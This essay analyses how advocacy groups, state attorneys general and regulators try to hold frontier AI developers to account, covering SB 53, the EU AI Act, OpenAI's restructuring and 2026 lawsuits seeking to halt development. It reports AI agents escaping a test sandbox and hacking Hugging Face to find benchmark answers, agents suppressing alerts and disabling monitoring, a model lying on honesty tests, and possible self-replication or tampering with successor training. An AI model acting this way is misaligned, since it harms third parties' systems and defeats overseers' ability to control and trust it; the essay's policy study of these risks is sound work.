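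A company can also interpret its rules narrowly. In August 2025 xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty. A week later xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force, but a similar dispute today would still depend on the meaning of a rule the company had written.

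Google's case shows how hard it can be to find out even which model a company has released. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. In February 2026 an updated version of its "Deep Think" mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google told the Midas Project that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new report. Gallagher reasonably suspects that Deep Think was already running on the newer model, but outsiders cannot check this.

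Developers also judge whether a model has reached the level at which their rules apply. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Complaints could add to this pressure. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" as a precaution, and the February dispute would probably not have arisen if it had chosen a lower rating.

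There is still a serious argument for letting companies write the rules. Gallagher cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who has argued that AI is changing too fast for legislators to define the best standards. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later laws, with companies disclosing what they do about risks and government bodies checking the claims. On this view, the Midas Project's complaints are useful even without a fine, because they show legislators which promises are too vague to enforce. But legislators weakened the checking more than any other part of SB 53 when they removed the audits.

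Like the sleep-app company, a frontier developer that breaks a promise can change the promise instead of the product. SB 53 allows a developer to weaken its framework if it publishes and justifies the change. A successful complaint under this law might therefore make the framework describe the developer's practices more accurately without making the model safer.

### The petitions over OpenAI's restructuring

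Civil society groups had more success with charity law. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later set up a for-profit company that the nonprofit controlled. In December 2024 it proposed to turn that company into a public benefit corporation, a business that must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would have received shares but lost control of the company.

Attorneys general protect the assets of charities, so OpenAI needed to satisfy those of California, where it is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. Public Citizen had been pressing California to examine OpenAI's nonprofit status since early 2024. In 2025 a coalition of several dozen nonprofits, foundations and labour groups, including the San Francisco Foundation, petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect the nonprofit's assets and move them to an independent charity. Former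 OpenAI employees, law professors and AI researchers including Geoffrey Hinton signed a separate open letter asking both attorneys general to stop OpenAI's restructuring plan and keep the nonprofit in charge.

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The company said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. By the tests used for other cases, this is fairly good evidence of influence, because the change came after the petitions and matched a central demand, and OpenAI acknowledged outside pressure. But the attorneys general were already investigating and could go to court, and Elon Musk was suing over the same plan. The groups probably strengthened the officials' position, though nobody can say whether the officials would have insisted on the same result alone.

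The review also gave the attorneys general influence over OpenAI's products. Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathy Jennings, wrote to OpenAI's board in September 2025 about how its products treated children. Bonta also wanted OpenAI to verify users' ages.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI's revised recapitalization plan to go ahead on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove the company's directors. Its safety committee can require safeguards or stop the release of a model, and directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide safety questions. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) attributes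 the concessions to a year-and-a-half investigation and "extensive negotiations".

This agreement goes further than SB 53 in preserving a body that can stop a release. But that body belongs to OpenAI, and most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the deal closed. Critics in the coalition doubted that such a board would be independent, and the groups did not get the independent charity they had asked for. A committee that reviews releases may also act too late to address dangers that arise earlier, since the models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing.

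Few other complaints could use the same method. Delay hurt OpenAI because it needed the attorneys general not to object before it could restructure, but delay by the authorities helps the developer in a normal model release. Google, Meta and xAI also have no charitable parent for an attorney general to protect.

### Who may complain under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives outsiders a clearer right to complain about AI products than about the models inside them. Under Article 85, any person or organisation with reason to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, whether or not they were harmed. The authority must take the complaint into account, but unlike European privacy law, the Act gives complainants no right to sue a regulator that neglects their complaint.

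Developers of general-purpose models, such as the GPT series, answer mainly to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. Article 89 gives "downstream providers", the companies that build AI systems on someone else's model, the right to complain about these developers. If the sleep app ran on an OpenAI model, the app's maker could complain that OpenAI had broken its duties, but the consumer group could not use this procedure. The app's maker may well prefer not to complain, since it depends on OpenAI for its product. A campaign group might qualify by releasing its own simple chatbot built on the model, but no group is publicly known to have tried this.

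Article 90 lets a panel of independent scientists send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it should be subject to the stricter rules for models with systemic risk. The California Assembly committee noted that such alerts can cover models below the Act's numerical thresholds. The Commission can then demand documents or evaluate the model itself, but it doesn't have to. A civil society group can send its evidence to the panel, which decides whether to issue an alert.

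| Route | Who may use it | What the authority must do |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 incident report | Anyone, about a critical safety incident | Nothing, though it may review the report |
| AI Act, Article 85 | Any person or organisation | Take the complaint into account |
| AI Act, Article 89 | Companies that build on the model | Not specified in the article |
| AI Act, Article 90 | The scientific panel | Nothing, though it may investigate |

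The European Commission can impose much larger penalties than California can. It can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers over general-purpose models took effect only in August 2026, so there has been little time to test them through complaints.

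### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act at first looked tougher than SB 53. The version legislators passed in 2025 allowed penalties of up to $30 million for repeat offences, the San Francisco Public Press reported, and let officials read most of what companies had redacted from their safety plans. It also required companies to report an event that showed an increased risk of serious harm, even if nobody had been hurt, which would have covered a stolen model before anyone misused it.

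Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The amendments cut the maximum penalty to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The law takes effect in January 2027. It leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general, so groups in New York, like those in California, will depend on a public official to enforce it.

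Illinois has also adopted a framework inspired by SB 53, according to Ziosi. If more states follow, a group that gets no response from one attorney general can take the same evidence to another. OpenAI and its competitors publish one set of safety documents for the whole country, so a single enforcement action could change what they publish everywhere.

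## Can advocates get a court to halt frontier AI development?

No court is known to have ordered an AI developer to stop building more capable models. Four nonprofits asked for such an order in November 2026, when they sued five leading developers. California law may well allow them to bring the case, but they are unlikely to get a court to halt all new models. A narrower order about how developers test and release dangerous models is more realistic. California's attorney general asked for something closer to that in his own lawsuit four days later.

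### The attack on Hugging Face

Both lawsuits rely on an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could hack. The test used AI agents, which are programs that let a model carry out tasks with little human direction. OpenAI meant to keep the agents in a sandbox, a test environment cut off from the internet. According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), the agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face's servers using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw.

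Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that they broke in to look for the answers to the cybersecurity test. The agents got into five customer datasets. OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it days later.

### The nonprofits' argument

On 12 November, four groups filed suit in San Francisco Superior Court against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies, which make Grok. One plaintiff is Public Citizen, the consumer group that had asked OpenAI to withdraw Sora 2. The other three, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, campaign on online safety and technology. The plaintiffs' lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

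In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, the groups begin their argument with the Hugging Face attack and four smaller incidents involving AI agents. In the smaller incidents, agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government health database without permission, sent the Philadelphia police a false report, and got round a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia. The news reports they cite attribute the first two of these to OpenAI's agents and the other two to Anthropic's. The groups will also need evidence against Google, Meta and SpaceX.

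The groups then quote the developers on how much worse things could get. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. A Google DeepMind paper warned that AI as capable as humans could plausibly arrive by 2030 and cause harms that "permanently destroy humanity". Elon Musk has spoken of "civilization destruction". In 2015 Sam Altman predicted that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world".

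These quotations vary in value as evidence. Courts usually let plaintiffs use a defendant's own statements against it, but Altman made his remark before OpenAI existed, and a general fear about AI is weak evidence about any particular model. The most useful statement is probably one from Anthropic. Two days before the lawsuit, in a filing for a planned share sale, the company told investors that the insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Companies can get into legal trouble for misleading investors, so they have reason to word such filings carefully, but also to list every conceivable danger so that nobody can later accuse them of hiding one.

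The groups add that the developers do not fully understand their models and have no reliable way to control them. They then have to show that this danger breaks the law. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups accuse the developers of endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computer systems. Either can amount to a public nuisance in California.

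A private party can normally sue over a public nuisance only if it has suffered some special harm. The nonprofits are suing under the Unfair Competition Law instead, which covers business practices that break other laws and has its own test for who may sue. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they call unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems
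- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The plaintiffs want an injunction to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). No formal response or hearing date is publicly known. The companies have several obvious defences.

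### Standing through diverted resources

The nonprofits' loss is less obvious than that of the families who sued over chatbots. Until 2004, almost anyone could sue on the public's behalf under California's Unfair Competition Law. After some lawyers used it to extract settlements from small businesses over trivial violations, voters limited private suits to plaintiffs who had suffered an injury and lost money or property because of the practice they were challenging.

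The groups claim that they had to divert resources from planned work to deal with the dangers of the companies' models. Suppose a child-safety group has budgeted $60,000 for an employee to work on phone use in schools. When AI agents start breaking into school records, the group moves her to helping schools respond. It has spent $60,000 on a problem it did not create, and the phone project has lost its only employee. If the group instead pays lawyers $60,000 to prepare a case against the developers, it spends the same amount, but only because it chose to sue.

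California's Supreme Court accepted the first kind of spending in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). Aetna, a health insurer, had a policy that allegedly punished doctors for referring patients to providers outside its network. The association's staff spent 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy and advising doctors how to respond. The court held unanimously that diverting staff time in this way can count as a loss of money or property. The group must be pursuing a genuine mission it already had, and the spending must be separate from the cost of the lawsuit.

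The US Supreme Court took a stricter view a year later in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). Doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion had challenged the federal drug regulator's decisions to make the abortion pill mifepristone easier to get. The associations said they had diverted time and money from other work to studies, petitions and public education. The court unanimously ruled that a group "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning against something it opposes. It contrasted this with an earlier case in which a property company had directly disrupted a housing counselling service's work by giving false information about vacant flats.

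Filing in state court helped the nonprofits because the federal ruling does not bind a California judge applying California law. The companies could argue that the voters who changed the law in 2004 borrowed the federal concept of injury, and that the Aetna decision drew on federal cases the US Supreme Court has since read more narrowly. But a trial judge has to follow Aetna unless the California Supreme Court overrules it.

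The groups still have to prove that they diverted resources from other work. The Alliance for Secure AI exists to work on dangers from AI, so the companies will probably say that responding to new models is its ordinary job. Public Citizen works on many other subjects and should find it easier to identify projects it set aside. One group with standing would probably be enough for the case to continue.

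### Harm that has not happened yet

The Unfair Competition Law allows an injunction against a company that merely "proposes to engage" in an unlawful practice. But judges are generally unwilling to ban something as a nuisance without evidence that harm is likely, not just possible.

Amodei's figure of 25% illustrates the difficulty, because it is one man's estimate for the whole future of AI. If the risk were spread evenly over the next 20 generations of models, each generation would have about a 1.4% chance of causing the disaster. The companies can argue that this is far too low to justify a ban. The groups can reply that judges should weigh a harm's severity as well as its likelihood, since nobody would let an airline carry passengers in a plane with a 1.4% chance of crashing on its first flight.

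The groups can also argue that some of the harm has already happened and that the developers knew the dangers. A similar argument succeeded in California, where courts held three companies liable for a public nuisance because they, or firms they had taken over, had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019. But the lead was already on the walls of people's homes, while the damage from AI agents has so far been limited. A judge could reasonably conclude that the hacks justify safer testing but not an end to new models.

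Courts in other states have been less receptive to this use of nuisance law. Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021 to treat an opioid manufacturer's marketing as a public nuisance, partly because it thought legislators should address the problem.

### How broad an order could be

An injunction has to be clear enough that a company knows what it must not do and a judge can punish a breach. It is unclear whether a ban on "new models" would cover a cheaper version of an existing model, or a model retrained to fix a security flaw. A ban on self-improvement would be even harder to write, because developers already use AI to write code and prepare training data for the next model. The judge would have to decide how much of this to allow.

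Judges also try not to forbid more than they need to. If the problem is that agents escape during tests, a judge could order better-isolated test systems, outside monitoring and prompt disclosure of escapes. The groups' best reply is that lesser measures have already failed. OpenAI thought it had isolated the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Boone reports that in October OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If nobody can reliably supervise a more capable model, stopping its development may be the only order that works.

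Several states have sued OpenAI with demands that a judge may find easier to accept.

| Plaintiffs | Defendants | Order sought on development | Could development continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four nonprofits, November 2026 | Five developers | No new models | No |
| Eight states, October 2026 | OpenAI | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values | Yes, but perhaps not of self-improving models |
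| Florida, motion of September 2026 | OpenAI | No new models without outside oversight | Yes, with oversight |
| California, November 2026 | OpenAI | An end to the unlawful practices and the nuisance | Yes, with safer practices |

OpenAI could meet Florida's condition by accepting an overseer. The eight states' condition is much stricter, since nobody yet has a reliable way to ensure that a model is aligned with human values. It could in practice amount to a ban on self-improving models.

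Florida's motion is still pending. After Florida filed it, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards. The motion may have influenced that decision, but the Hugging Face attack had already given OpenAI a strong reason to pause. Because the pause is voluntary, OpenAI can end it at any time.

Unlike the 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause, an injunction granting the nonprofits' broader demand would bind all five companies at once, so none of them would lose ground to the other four by obeying. It would not bind developers in China or American companies that the groups did not sue.

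### Free speech and federal power

The companies could argue that the First Amendment protects both writing software and the text a model produces. A ban on new models would then be censorship in advance, which American courts very rarely allow. The judge in the Garcia case against Character.AI did not decide whether a chatbot's output is speech.

The nonprofits can answer that they object to what the models do, such as breaking into computers, not to any opinion. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court agreed that computer code is speech but upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function. The same reasoning could support a ban on releasing a model that hacks, but it gives much less support to a ban on every new model, including those that would mostly answer questions.

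Federal policy is also against the groups, though that may matter less in court than in politics. The Trump administration has so far declined to regulate AI on a large scale, fearing that doing so would help China, but a president's policy does not override state law. Congress could override it, but the Democrats, who had just won control of Congress when the groups sued, favoured regulation.

Without a federal law to rely on, the companies could invoke the constitutional limits on state interference with interstate trade. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states bore most of the cost. The nonprofits have a stronger position in some ways than California did, because most of the companies are based in California. However, if the federal government told the judge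 that a halt would endanger national security, the judge would probably take the warning seriously.

### Whether a judge should decide

Perhaps the hardest objection for the groups to answer is that a trial judge is the wrong person to decide whether frontier development should stop. California judges can refuse an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law if it would involve them in complex economic policy that legislators or specialist agencies are better placed to settle. In this case, a judge would have to weigh a disputed risk of extinction against the benefits of new models to medicine, business and defence, after hearing from a limited number of expert witnesses.

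The companies can also point out that Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models, and that legislators then passed SB 53 without such a ban. An injunction would give the nonprofits more than SB 1047 offered.

The groups have a decent legal answer. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), California's Supreme Court held that nobody can use the Unfair Competition Law to attack a practice that legislators have clearly permitted, but that legislators do not permit a practice merely by failing to ban it. SB 53 leaves other legal remedies intact. No US agency is known to be responsible for approving frontier models before release, so a judge who declined to act would leave the decision to the developers.

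Even a judge who accepted most of the groups' case might therefore order only safer testing. Surviving the companies' motions to dismiss would still be valuable, because the groups could then demand internal documents. But an order might come too late. The ACLU's case against Clearview took two years to settle, and developers could release several generations of models in that time unless the judge first granted a temporary injunction.

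### California's own case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November in the same court. Both suits are based on the same law and incident, but Bonta had subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September, six weeks before the nonprofits sued. There is no evidence that either suit prompted the other.

California Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI of recklessness and deception. His office alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. The company had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and with constant oversight. If the state can prove that OpenAI gave these assurances and failed to meet them, it won't need to show that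 a catastrophe is coming.

According to Xinhua, OpenAI also admitted to the state's investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, a figure that no campaign group could have obtained. It had publicly disclosed 27, so the public had not heard about more than 50 of them, unless the two totals count different kinds of event. In one known attack, agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

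California and OpenAI disagree about how far the company cooperated. Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about "the full universe of incidents". The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) describes this as an accusation of obstruction.

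OpenAI told Boone that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office, published technical and independent reports, and strengthened its safeguards. It also complained that the state was singling it out over a problem identified by "every major AI lab" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). That is a reasonable argument for industry-wide rules, but a company can't usually excuse its own conduct by pointing to its competitors. The argument might still help OpenAI if the judge has to decide what a reasonably careful developer would have done.

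Bonta is suing under the Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. He wants orders to end the practices and remove the danger, restitution, any profits from the practices, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The total penalty will depend on what counts as a violation. Together, the defendants would owe $400,000 if each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, or $5 billion if a million customers had been misled and each customer counted as one. Large totals are possible, since Johnson & Johnson had to pay $302 million under California's consumer protection laws for about 240,000 violations in its marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

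The introduction to the state's complaint mentions Hugging Face's warning to OpenAI and quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the danger of losing control. It mentions neither SB 53 nor any advocacy group, so there is no sign that the Midas Project's allegations about missing risk tiers shaped the case. Bonta could still use a breach of SB 53 as one of the unlawful practices in his claim. But SB 53 mainly lets him seek penalties for broken promises and missing reports, while the older laws let him ask a judge to order changes to how OpenAI tests its models.

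Bonta is more likely than the nonprofits to win an order. As attorney general, he doesn't have to show that his office lost money or property, and he can base his case on an attack that has already happened. The judge could also grant most of what he wants without deciding whether frontier AI should exist.

### A lawsuit against slowing down

Developers can also be sued for trying to slow down. On 18 September 2026, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division in federal court in California. They accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to "pace the frontier" (Law360, *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*). They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, who they say would get less for their money if the models improved more slowly.

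Most of the alleged coordination took place in public on a single day. According to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), Amodei published an essay on 12 September urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, agreed with his proposals the same day. Amodei had anticipated the legal problem and suggested that the government issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work.

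The subscribers have to prove an agreement, and endorsing the same idea in public is not necessarily an agreement to act on it. Altman's reply is ambiguous, since he may have meant work that OpenAI could do alone. Asking the government for rules is also generally protected from antitrust claims.

If the companies did agree to slow down, safety might not excuse the agreement under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected the defence because competitors cannot justify restricting competition by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

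The subscribers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-making companies decide how safety works. The nonprofits don't trust the developers to police themselves either. But the nonprofits are using executives' warnings as evidence, and the subscribers are using executives' support for a slowdown, so the two lawsuits together give executives a reason to say less in public.

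A court-ordered halt would largely avoid the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a judge are not making a deal with each other. A settlement in which the five developers ended the nonprofits' case by jointly promising not to train larger models would be riskier, because subscribers could argue that this too was an agreement to restrict competition. Before signing, the companies might want the kind of government waiver that Amodei had suggested.

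## Which risks does the complaint channel miss?

Civil society groups miss most dangers that only a developer can see, and their complaints often take too long to stop the dangers they do spot. HireVue took longer to announce one change after EPIC complained about the company than OpenAI took to release six models between February and November 2026.

Groups have based their complaints on evidence visible from outside the company, such as a privacy policy, a chat log or an altered photograph. The complaint channel misses risks that leave no such evidence, as well as visible risks that no authority has the power to address.

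### Models used only inside the company

A developer can use a model internally for months before customers see it. During that time outsiders can't test it or read its safety report. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, argues that some of the worst loss-of-control risks may arise in this period. For example, a misaligned model might run copies of itself without permission or tamper with its successor's training.

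Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that checks on a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development.

SB 53 covers internal use, but only through confidential reports. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to Paul Hastings' *California Enacts New AI Safety and Transparency Laws*. A digest of the bill published by the news organisation CalMatters lists these summaries among the documents exempt from public records requests, so a campaign group can't use them as evidence.

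### Dangerous abilities found in confidential tests

Outside experts often test models before release, but their contracts limit what they can tell anyone except the developer. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from such contracts. Testers sign non-disclosure agreements and need OpenAI's written approval before they publish. Anything an unreleased model produces counts as confidential. If a tester found that such a model could help design a pathogen, they could warn OpenAI but would break the contract by warning a campaign group.

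Confidentiality can also hide how close a company is to one of its own warning levels. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version of the same report. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two.

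METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A group with only the public version would have had little reason to suspect this.

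### Harms that are rare, delayed or thinly spread

Suppose a chatbot gives a wrong drug dose in one of every million conversations about health, and people have 50 million such conversations a week. About 50 people a week would then get a wrong dose, in different towns and countries. A doctor who sees one of them will probably assume the patient misread something.

A campaign group would struggle to find this fault by testing, because it would need about three million test conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. The group in the sleep-app example needed twelve accounts. The developer could search its own records, but only if it knew what to look for.

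Harms that appear slowly pose a different problem. Florida alleges that ChatGPT weakens critical thinking. If it does so in schoolchildren, the effect may take years to show up in their work, and by then few children who have never used a chatbot may remain for comparison.

The wrong doses would reach about 2,600 people a year, but they would not count as a catastrophe under SB 53, partly because each is a separate incident. Booth (2025) reported in Time that critics object that the law leaves out smaller risks.

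### Conduct that no law clearly forbids

No US statute expressly forbids developers from using AI to build more capable AI, even if the process eventually runs without people. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes calls for new regulation of this practice after METR reported how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Ziosi also lists the practice among the problems California still has to address.

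The four nonprofits that sued in November argue that existing California law forbids it, but no court has ruled on that. Until one does, a group has a stronger case if the company has said something false about what it is doing. A company that openly takes a large risk may therefore be harder to complain about than a more careful one that exaggerates its precautions.

### Secrets kept for security

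On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they said the public faced no immediate threat.

Outside groups can't check that assurance or work out which companies need to replace their software. But there is a good reason for the secrecy here: publishing the methods would help attackers before anyone had fixed the affected systems. A complaint that forced full disclosure could do more harm than good. Other governments are better placed to check. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a US briefing, confirmed that the discovery was valid and also saw no immediate threat.

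### Models that nobody can recall

A developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, as with the models Meta has released. A court can order the company to take down the download page, but the copies will still work.

Orders against foreign developers have a similar weakness. Italy could order DeepSeek to stop handling Italians' data, but it had no authority over the company's work in China. DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026 and described it as three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. If that estimate is right, a complaint that kept an American model off the market for a year might delay the same abilities by only about six months. The delay could still be useful, particularly if the main danger was the American developer losing control of its own model.

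### Fourteen months against ten

Suppose a group had complained about GPT-5.3-Codex when OpenAI released it in February 2026, and OpenAI had taken as long to respond as HireVue did.

| Months after the complaint | HireVue, from November 2019 | OpenAI, from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | EPIC complains | GPT-5.3-Codex |
| 1 | – | GPT-5.4 |
| 2 | – | GPT-5.5 |
| 4 | Stops using facial analysis | – |
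| 5 | – | GPT-5.6, and the attack on Hugging Face |
| 7 | – | GPT-6 Astra |
| 9 | – | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 14 | Announces the change | April 2027 |

OpenAI would announce its response in April 2027. It had already released five newer models by November 2026, and at that pace it would have released seven or eight by April. Even if OpenAI had acted within four months, the time HireVue took to stop using the feature, two newer models would already have been out.

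Other cases have moved faster than HireVue's. Italy acted against DeepSeek within two days of a complaint, and OpenAI launched parental controls 34 days after the Raines sued. Groups can also complain about a company's practice instead of a particular model, since a complaint about one model's faulty safeguard may be out of date by the time a regulator reads it. The Midas Project's objection to missing risk tiers, for example, would apply to the next release as much as to the last one.

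Delay matters much more when nobody can undo the harm, as when someone is killed with an AI-designed weapon. A job candidate whom HireVue's software scored unfairly in 2019 could still apply elsewhere, and a court could in principle have awarded compensation.

If a model had a 0.5% chance each month of causing an irreversible disaster, and a complaint led to an order stopping it after four months, there would be a 2% chance that the disaster had already happened. If the order took fourteen months, the chance would be almost 7%. The late order would still be worth having, because it would remove the risk from every later month. But if the danger came from a single step, such as publishing the weights, an order a week later would achieve very little.

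### Where outsiders get their evidence

Much of the evidence about frontier models comes from the developers themselves, as it did in the complaints about GPT-4 and the missing risk tiers. Developers' safety reports sometimes include findings by outside testers. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, for example, the group tested GPT-5.6 for deception and sabotage for OpenAI's July safety report. But the developer still decides which tests to commission and how much of the results to publish.

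Independent researchers and victims such as Hugging Face are a second source of information. OpenAI's agents also took over a German wiki, and the company reportedly knew for months before independent researchers made it public, according to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026). Around the end of September, OpenAI alerted more than 100 organisations to misaligned activity by its agents. Some may not have known about it until then.

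Leaks and departing staff can show what a company knew, which is often the hardest thing for outsiders to prove. Leaked research helped stop a version of Instagram for children, and former employees signed the open letter against OpenAI's restructuring. Secrecy agreements limit what such people can say, and Booth writes that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had complained about restrictive ones.

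### Who can safely blow the whistle

SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting a serious danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that older California rules already protected people who reported lawbreaking. SB 53 mainly adds protection for reporting a catastrophic danger even if the company has broken no law, which could help expose conduct that campaign groups can't complain about.

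The law also bans contracts that stop these employees from making protected reports. Without that ban, a company could defeat the protection with a broad non-disclosure agreement, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, National Law Review reports.

But according to Paul Hastings, the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the servers and notices strange traffic might not qualify, though a researcher who tests whether models can escape would.

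Early drafts of the bill covered all employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists the removal of contractors among the late changes. This is a large omission, because contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* adds that the law doesn't provide for compensatory or punitive damages, so employees who sue over a dismissal and win may not recover their losses.

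Out of Control's *More on SB 53* takes the opposite view and warns that the whistleblower rules have "serious side-effects". It also notes that California already had significant general protections. An engineer SB 53 doesn't cover could still rely on those protections when reporting a suspected crime, but they might not apply to reports of a danger that breaks no law.

For civil society groups, the biggest gap is in which reports are protected. SB 53 protects employees who report to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not those who tell EPIC, the Midas Project or a newspaper.

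OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak, around the start of October 2026 for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who knew of no law that protects such disclosures and thought there probably shouldn't be one. Such a law could let an employee give trade secrets or dangerous technical details to any group that claimed to work on safety.

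The public doesn't know exactly what the three researchers fired by OpenAI shared, so it is too early to call them whistleblowers. Korbak says he was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes the company's statement that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The researchers argue that their dismissal will make colleagues afraid to raise concerns. If they are right, even employees whom the law protects may keep quiet.

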